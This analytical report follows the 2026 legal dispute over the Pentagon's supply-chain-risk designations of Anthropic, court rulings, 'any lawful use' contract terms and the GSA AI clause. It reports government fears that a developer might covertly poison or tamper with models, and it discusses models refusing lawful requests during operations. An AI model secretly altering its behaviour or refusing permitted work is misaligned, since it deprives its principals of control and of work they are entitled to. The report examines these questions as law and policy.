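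The sources also give different deadlines. The BBC reported that Hegseth's six-month deadline fell in late August, whereas MeriTalk reported that Pentagon offices and defense contractors had until September 29 to remove Anthropic's software. The BBC could not establish why the removal ran late. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military technology at Georgetown University, thought the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play". She said Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that removing it quickly would have been difficult.

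Michael said the change had gone well. Military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, he said, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He gave no test results. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. This is a good reason to buy several models, but the Pentagon could have done so without excluding Anthropic.

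Another official told Vincent that someone using Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents (programs in which a model does tasks on its own) or connect a model to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the replacement models perform.

The exclusion also affected Anthropic's other business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on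 the Nasdaq on November 19, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### Mythos

On April 7, about a month after the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration.

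Around the same time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was writing rules to let agencies use Mythos. NASA and the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, had reportedly begun to deploy it. One part of the department was therefore reported to be adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the company's products. A source told the BBC that Pentagon employees had used Claude tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

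In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because the model was particularly good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and that the whole government was handling it.

### Essential and dangerous

Judge Lin thought the government's behavior made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Within about a week, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, then designated it a threat, while his under secretary was close to signing a contract with it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon also contradicted itself by requiring up to six more months of service while prohibiting other contractors from using Claude.

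The government's best answer is that a supplier can be dangerous because its product is essential. Thayer argued that this danger does not depend on any wish to sabotage. On this view, Hegseth's two threats had the same purpose, since either would have ended Anthropic's influence over how the military used Claude. The phase-out also makes sense, because removing Claude overnight, with a war about to begin, could have caused the disruption the Pentagon feared. And the government can use Mythos to find software flaws without depending on it in battle.

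This explains why the Pentagon might want to drop an unreliable supplier. But the government also claimed in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. The phase-out is still defensible under that claim, because the Pentagon had already tested the copies it was using and Anthropic could not change them.

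The Defense Production Act threat is harder to explain, because a company forced to supply new models would have more reason to tamper with them. Signing the contract would not have removed that danger either, yet on February 24 Hegseth had told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting any lawful use. Judge Lin treated the government's later position as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company.

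Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile. That could explain why the Pentagon's view changed between the February meeting and the designation, but it does not explain the email Michael sent on March 4, after he had finished the memorandum.

### Relations in late 2026

Judge Lin ruled against the government on August 27. About a week later, Michael posted on X that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, which left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government urged the judges to refuse on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad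 significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that companies using Anthropic's models in federal contracts face legal risk and possible disruption.

The White House seemed friendlier than the Pentagon. Trump met Amodei there twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and the BBC took the meetings as a sign that relations were improving.

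On November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic had insisted on in the contract talks, and Judge Lin had found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. Michael may have had the company's standard commercial terms in mind.

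The interviewer also asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Michael said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His denial was narrower than the official statement in October, and it leaves open whether parts of the department still use Claude for something else.

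## Is a supplier's usage restriction a supply-chain risk in law?

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, and the courts have split over the designations. Judge Lin struck down the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the military's national security systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress wrote both laws with tampering in mind, and neither mentions usage policies. The judges had to decide whether a supplier's open restrictions on its product pose the same kind of danger as tampering.

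### What each law allows

Section 3252 lets the secretary of defense exclude a company from supplying information technology for national security systems, such as those that support intelligence work, command military forces or form part of a weapon. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and state in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce a supply-chain risk. The secretary must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones the department considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

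The law does not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier. Judge Lin presumed that Congress left out the usual protections for contractors because it expected the targets to be foreign adversaries, who mostly have no due process rights in American courts.

An exclusion under § 3252 can also cover products that another contractor builds into a national security system, but not equipment that a contractor only uses while doing the work. The statute gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or a defense contractor's unrelated business.

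The head of any executive agency can use § 4713, which covers information technology generally, including software and cloud services, whether or not it goes into a national security system. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The agency head must then make the same two written findings as under § 3252 and notify Congress. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may act first and complete the notice steps afterward.

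According to the D.C. Circuit case record, the Pentagon's designation took effect as soon as the department notified Anthropic on March 4. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, ten days after it sued.

An agency that uses § 4713 can exclude the supplier from its own purchases and direct its contractors to leave the supplier out of their subcontracts. An early critique on Lawfare, a website about national security law, noted that the 2018 act could bar a company from all federal contracts. That would require a different kind of order under another part of the act, and the Pentagon did not issue one against Anthropic. Before this case, the only publicly reported use of either law's powers that Lawfare found was in September 2025.

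Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, but a company challenging a § 3252 exclusion goes to federal district court, so Anthropic had to sue in both.

### The two definitions

Both laws define a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will interfere with a product or system in a way that affects how it works. The wording differs at several points:

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
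|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the interference affects | A national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance | An information technology product or service, at any stage from design to retirement |
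| The result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information in it |

The first row matters a great deal to Anthropic because an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance is hard to describe as an adversary, but it is plainly a person in the legal sense, which includes companies.

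Section 3252 uses the verb "subvert", which suggests hostility or at least concealment. Section 4713 uses "manipulate", and people can manipulate something for good reasons, openly, and even with the owner's knowledge. Section 4713 also applies to the product itself, so the Pentagon needed to show only a risk to Claude, whereas § 3252 required it to show a risk to the military system that contained Claude.

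Some wording in both laws favors Anthropic. Each law's list of forbidden acts begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and each law permits exclusion only when it is necessary and no milder measure would be enough.

### The California judgment

Judge Lin's injunction of March 26 restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

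Michael argued in his memorandum that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in § 3252. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, reading the definition as "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms. If it did, the secretary could exclude any company he found difficult, and the limits Congress put in the law would have no effect.

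The government's better argument was that Anthropic might act secretly. Lawfare reported that at a hearing in July, the government said it feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private view of morality could endanger troops and civilians. Such guardrails would be covert, and so closer to what § 3252 covers. The government also argued that courts should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about these threats. Lin accepted that deference was due but found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would install hidden guardrails. The government was inferring future sabotage from open disagreement and from one executive's questions about an operation.

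She also found procedural failures that would have counted against the designation even if the Pentagon had been right about the risk. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, and Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation the law requires. Michael provided the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said reorganizations in 2025 had moved responsibility for AI assessments to his office, but the Pentagon did not show that it had amended the regulation that assigns the task to the under secretary for intelligence.

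The Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement rules to remove Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government replied that those rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, which is a fair concern given how many contractors had built Claude into their products. Lin answered that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum and that the ordinary rules seem to have ways of handling subcontractors.

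### The government's retreat

The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders "would alter or even shut off" the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic explained that it could not reach a deployed model. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning" and told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

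The change does not prove bad faith on its own, because officials should correct themselves when they learn how a technology works. But the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic on the basis of the mistaken claim. It had not given the company a chance to point out the error first, which Lin treated as a constitutional problem.

### Due process and retaliation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away certain interests. Damage to a company's reputation does not trigger this requirement by itself, but it can when the government also removes a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts. Lin relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court held that the label had deprived Hesai of a protected interest and that the government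 should have given it notice first.

The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterward. Lin replied that the government may act before a company can object only when the matter is urgent. She saw no urgency, because the existing copies of Claude could not change and the Pentagon decided when to install new ones.

Her finding of retaliation rested on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the discouraging effect. It argued that a dispute over contract terms is not protected speech, and that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without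 penalty and that the Pentagon acted only after the refusal.

The last point is serious, and Lin answered it mainly by pointing to the timing and the government's own words. Anthropic's restrictions had applied throughout the relationship, and nobody had recorded a concern about the company's trustworthiness until the argument became public. Trump and Hegseth then attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology in the same posts that announced its punishment. Michael's memorandum complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". At oral argument, the judge asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

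The memorandum also cited Anthropic's contract terms and its alleged demand for a say in operations, and a more deferential judge could have found those grounds enough to justify the designation without the complaints about publicity. Lin thought the measures were too broad to be explained by those concerns. Civilian agencies with no role in national security had to stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban covered any business between a defense contractor and Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorized the ban but had never withdrawn it.

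Although Anthropic won a permanent injunction, Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken no final action that the company could challenge under the law on agency sanctions. The injunction still allows agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Lin refused the government's request to delay the injunction by a week.

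### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. In May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government.

MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, after Lin's judgment, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". The majority, Katsas and Rao, took much the same position. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but held that the designation before them did not require a "bad motive".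 They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Once motive no longer mattered, the majority could treat training as the relevant conduct. If designing a product to decline some uses counts as manipulating it, a developer manipulates a model each time it trains the model to refuse. The Pentagon then had to show a risk that Anthropic would train its models to refuse military work.

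Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Anthropic would train a future Claude to decline military work that officials considered necessary and the contract allowed. He found "ample support" for that fear in Claude's past refusals, the Pentagon's need for new versions and the unresolved argument over terms.

This reasoning does not depend on a backdoor or remote access, so the government's retreat in California did little harm to its case in Washington. The Pentagon also did not have to prove that Anthropic would add new restrictions, because the judges asked only whether the fear was reasonable.

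The opinion is harder to accept where Katsas describes the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Trained restrictions make a model decline requests but do not shut it down, and Anthropic cannot switch off a copy on the Pentagon's network. A refusal at the wrong moment could still cause an operation to fail, but the model would keep running, and an operator could rephrase the request or give it other work.

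The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. In its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus for the determination." If a company's contract position and the way it trains its product are sufficient grounds for a designation, the government can say it would have acted without the company's public criticism. The majority rejected the due process claim too.

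### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson disagreed about what § 4713 means. She thought a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply-chain risk and so gave the government no power to blacklist the company, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain*. In her view, openness matters even though the law uses the words "any person" and "manipulate".

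The dissenting judge had been blunter in May, when she told the lawyers that she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness" despite Michael's best efforts to find some. She also called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Axios reported. In her dissent, she warned that any replacement supplier would face the same pressure.

The structure of the definition gives her reading some support. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which are all things a supplier would try to hide from its customer. If the phrase covered any change a developer makes to its own product, listing sabotage would be redundant, because every act of sabotage would already count as manipulation.

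The majority can point to the same list, in which Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had used "an adversary" in the older law. If it had wanted to cover only hostile suppliers, it could have repeated "maliciously" or kept "an adversary."

Henderson's reading also depends on what counts as upfront. Anthropic's two contract restrictions clearly qualify. The model's training is harder to classify, because nobody can list in advance every request it will decline. The Pentagon could argue that it knew about the policy but not what the product would do, though the same is true of every large language model, including those from suppliers it prefers.

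### Where the courts really differ

The courts differed over motive because they applied different statutes. The statute Lin applied required an adversary who might subvert a system, while the one the D.C. Circuit majority applied required only a person who might manipulate a product. Judges could therefore agree on every fact and still reach both results.

Both laws require a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, so their wording does not explain why the courts treated that finding differently. Lin found that the Pentagon had merely recited it in its § 3252 papers. The appeals court let the § 4713 designation stand and accepted Hegseth's wish for a quick and complete break. The courts' standards for reviewing an official's judgment were similar on paper, but Lin looked for evidence that the Pentagon had considered alternatives, while Katsas deferred more to the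 secretary.

Lin and Katsas also disagreed about the Pentagon's control over updates. Lin considered it a safeguard, because the department can test a new model and decline to install it. Katsas thought the military could not stay on an old model for long. Both are right, because the Pentagon can reject any one update but can't reject every update without falling behind. The quality of its testing therefore matters.

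The constitutional rulings conflict more directly, since the First Amendment is the same in both courts. The best explanation is that Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the insults, together with the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the § 4713 designation. That explains only part of the conflict, because Lin also relied on the wording of Michael's memorandum. The appeals judges had it too, since Henderson discussed it at the hearing. Lin thought the complaints about the press revealed the real motive, while the D.C. Circuit thought the designation could stand without them.

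Section 4713 gives suppliers notice and a chance to respond, though urgent cases can delay both. Section 3252 provides neither, which might justify stricter due process requirements from the courts. Still, Lin relied mainly on a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic.

### Consequences for other suppliers

Under the majority's reading, the definition in § 4713 could fit nearly every company that sells language models. These companies all supply new versions of their models and train them to decline some requests. OpenAI accepted any lawful use, but its models are still trained to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon might one day consider one of those refusals an obstacle to authorized work.

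A usage restriction that exists only in a contract should be less likely to count as a supply-chain risk, because it does not change the product's design, and a supplier that enforces it only by suing has not manipulated anything. But an agency can fear that a developer will build the restriction into its next model, as the Pentagon argued about Anthropic. A company that sells radios under a restrictive license is less exposed, unless its software can disable the radios. In that case, even a license that expires when the customer stops paying might count as manipulating the product to deny its use.

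The ruling may be narrower in practice. The majority relied on the combination of built-in restrictions and an unresolved contract dispute, and few suppliers will have both. An agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary, and a court can reject an unreasonable finding. But a supplier would need these limits during a dispute with its customer, and they offer much less protection then than when the two are getting along.

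The majority's reasoning also gives developers a reason to be less open, since Anthropic's public description of its training became evidence against it. A company that kept quiet about its refusals would give an agency less to cite, although hidden restrictions are a much better example of the danger Congress had in mind. Henderson's reading would reward disclosure, but it would also let a supplier make a product as restrictive as it liked and avoid § 4713 by announcing the restrictions, leaving the agency to rely on ordinary procurement rules.

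Government contractors felt the effects while both cases were still pending. Trade associations told Judge Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among their members, which did not know how to handle products containing work Claude had helped produce. They feared that the government could designate them too, without findings or a fair process. TechNet (2026) and other technology industry groups also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did civil liberties organizations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. These employees were supporting their employers' competitor, which suggests that they saw the designation as a threat to the industry.

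Supporters of the designation think the industry's fears are misplaced. The majority's approach to motive is close to that of Thayer, who sees a supplier's power over critical technology as a risk whatever the supplier's intentions. Hegseth celebrated the ruling on X, writing "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", and his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "completely validates the Department's position". Parnell's claim goes too far, because the majority said it had no quarrel with a judgment that found the Pentagon's parallel designation unlawful.

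Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, observed that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. Thayer's argument explains why a buyer might want to leave such a supplier, and even want its contractors to leave too, but it gives less reason to call the supplier a security risk. Anthropic's opponents would say the label is simply the legal route Congress provided for keeping a product out of the supply chain. But the label also damages the company's reputation with customers unconnected to the Pentagon.

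### The pending appeals

In October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. A majority of those judges must vote for a rehearing, and appeals courts rarely grant one. The designation remains in force while the judges decide, because the court refused to suspend it in April.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it has now done. Lin's August judgment was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled.

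If the Ninth Circuit reviews the August judgment, it could uphold the district judge's reading of § 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit, because the definitions differ. Upholding her finding of retaliation would be harder to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A conflict over retaliation would give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to take the case than a dispute over the word "manipulate". Only one appeals court has interpreted that word in this setting, and Congress could replace it.

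## Which contract terms take control away from the supplier?

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this a rule for all suppliers in an AI strategy memorandum to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract the Pentagon uses to buy AI services.

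The rule covers an office chatbot as well as a targeting tool. Hegseth left the contract language to his officials, and the Pentagon had not released any when LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, discussed the memorandum. The wording matters because a lawful-use term can either cancel the supplier's list of prohibited uses and leave the model as it is, or require the supplier to deliver a model that carries out every lawful request, which would affect filters and training too. Hegseth's complaint about usage policies suggests he meant the first.

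Hegseth dealt with training in a separate rule. The rule bars the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and Hegseth gave his AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity. A supplier could follow this rule and still train its model to decline questions about nerve agents, because that refusal concerns safety rather than ideology. However, the Pentagon might not accept the distinction, since it has called Anthropic's views on AI safety "ideological".

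### What "lawful" leaves open

Under a lawful-use term, the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of war still bind the government. The supplier loses only the power to forbid what those laws allow, so the term's effect depends on how much they allow.

In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) told Hegseth that the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the Pentagon's AI program, but these two gaps closely match the restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep. A commander may lawfully use an autonomous weapon, though its use must still comply with the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

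Some protections that people might expect "lawful" to include are only Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive without asking Congress. A contract that allows any lawful use doesn't settle whether a use that violates the directive is unlawful.

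The Pentagon has a practical argument for the term. It buys models from many companies, and a single standard lets its lawyers answer each question once for all of them. A company can also revise its usage policy whenever it chooses, while changing a statute takes an act of Congress.

### From permission to capability

In June 2026, Trump went further than Hegseth. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defense and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their personnel depend on for missions. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

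Hegseth's rule limits what a supplier may forbid, whereas Trump's order limits what it is able to do. A company that accepted any lawful use but could still shut the model off would comply with Hegseth's rule but not Trump's order. Developers that host their own models would struggle to comply with the order, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off. Anthropic would have less difficulty with Claude Gov, since it can't reach the copies on classified networks. But an agency might argue that a legal right to end a license also lets a supplier prevent use, in which case a purely contractual restriction could violate the order too.

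Trump told agencies that, as far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. This applies even when the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House.

The same memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance with AI, but it creates no right that anyone outside the government can enforce. A supplier that thought an agency had broken this rule would need a promise in its own contract to sue.

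### The March draft for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. The White House budget office had already issued guidance on how agencies should use and buy AI. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In December, the budget office followed with documentation requirements for AI contractors and told agencies to revise their buying policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

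GSA's first draft of clause GSAR 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. Software sellers commonly reserve the right to withdraw a license if the customer breaks its terms. Under the draft clause, the supplier would have had to keep serving an agency even if it objected to the agency's conduct.

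GSA also wrote that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the developer. It added that this did not require retraining the model or changing its weights. A supplier would apparently have had to remove a filter that blocked lawful requests, but could have left in place any refusals the model learned in training.

The distinction would have been hard to apply. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals from Claude in 2025, its staff wanted answers and had little reason to care whether a filter or the model's training was responsible. Under the draft, the supplier would have had to fix refusals caused by a filter but not those caused by training, and the agency would often have needed the supplier to tell it which kind it had. GSA also didn't define "discretionary". A refusal required by law would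 not have counted, but a company might decline a request partly from principle and partly from fear of being sued, and it was unclear whether that would count.

GSA's clause overrode any conflicting company terms, including those of a developer that had no contract with the government. Suppose a reseller offers an agency a model whose developer prohibits surveillance. The agency could have disregarded the prohibition, but it would have remained in the reseller's agreement with the developer. The reseller would have had to break one agreement or the other, and the developer could have responded by cutting off the reseller's access to the model. GSA made the contractor, in this case the reseller, responsible for the developer's compliance, so the reseller bore the risk.

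The draft would also have made monitoring harder. Its "eyes off" rules would have let a supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government would have seen a log of each occasion. A developer would have had no clear permission to read the data to look for breaches of its usage policy.

Suppliers would have kept more freedom over updates. They would have had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a new model before it replaced the old one, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. They would also have had to report some changes within seven days of identifying them, including changes that materially increased bias or weakened safety guardrails. Neither duty would have let the government block a new version. GSA's wording did not clearly cover changes that made a model refuse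 more requests, unless the extra refusals counted as worse performance.

An agency and a supplier could have agreed to change the license, refusal and notice terms in an individual order, but not the rule that the clause overrode commercial terms.

### Industry's objections and the final clause

After industry criticized the March draft, GSA published a narrower version on June 17, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due August 3. The new license covered only the model's commercially available features, and only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. An agency that bought a model to summarize benefit claims could no longer rely on the license to use it for investigations.

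The narrower license also reduced the effect of overriding a company's terms. In March, the two provisions together would have overridden nearly any usage restriction that went beyond the law. In June, a restriction conflicted with the license only if it interfered with the work the agency had bought.

Contractors still objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model and can't make its developer comply. For example, they couldn't guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a developer's staff from reviewing content. The coalition represents companies that would have carried the liability, but its description of the problem is convincing, because a small integrator has little power to change a large AI developer's standard terms. The coalition asked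 GSA to let the clause override commercial terms only on the security of government data, and to protect contractors from liability when a developer refused to cooperate.

PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to open-weight developers were unworkable. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". He objected to rules that would bind a company for having made a model, even if the company never handled the government's data.

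GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. The clause is a class deviation, a change an agency makes to its own buying rules before completing a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through a rulemaking with public comment. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedules in a November 6 update.

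The final version applies only when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. GSA met much of Andrews's objection by passing duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to be accurate and objective, so the clause still covers training, but less strictly.

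GSA did not accept the industry's main request, and the clause still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warned that contractors remain responsible for models they do not control. This gives the government influence over developers it has no contract with, because a reseller has good reason to drop a model whose developer won't accept the government's terms.

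GSA seems to have kept the narrower license. Mondaq listed three changes that GSA made to the intellectual property terms after June, and none of them widened the license. It is less clear whether GSA kept the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring did not mention the ban when comparing the first two drafts, and Will did not mention it when describing the final clause. These omissions are weak evidence that GSA dropped it.

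The final clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or worsens the model's performance. The government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

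### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic's competitors are harder to examine because the public has seen only parts of them. OpenAI published the most. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the company's chosen excerpts from its February contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI listed three prohibitions of its own: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

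OpenAI said it supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. It runs and updates its own filters, and cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government. It said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. OpenAI argued that these arrangements made its agreement stronger than Anthropic's, because other developers had removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This criticism is fair for Claude Gov, which has no filter that can block a request.

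The agreement Google reached in April permits "all lawful use", a source confirmed to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Most other details come from outlets that summarized reporting by The Information, a technology news site. According to 9to5Google, Google must help adjust its "safety settings and filters at the government's request" and has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". PYMNTS quoted a passage in which the two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google's public statement contains a similar commitment but does not describe the contract.

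Less is known about xAI. Warren cited an Axios report that the company agreed in February to supply its Grok model for classified systems. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies "for lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but gave no contract terms. Two months later, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the lawful-use standard.

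| | OpenAI | Google | xAI and the other five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses allowed | All lawful purposes (published) | All lawful use (reported) | Lawful operational use (announced) |
| Stated limits | Surveillance, autonomous weapons, high-stakes decisions (published) | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight (reported) | None announced |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only (published) | Classified networks (announced) | Classified networks (announced) |
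| Who controls the filters | OpenAI (published) | Google, which must adjust them on request (reported) | Not announced |
| Supplier's right to end the agreement | If the Pentagon breaks the terms (published) | Not reported | Not announced |

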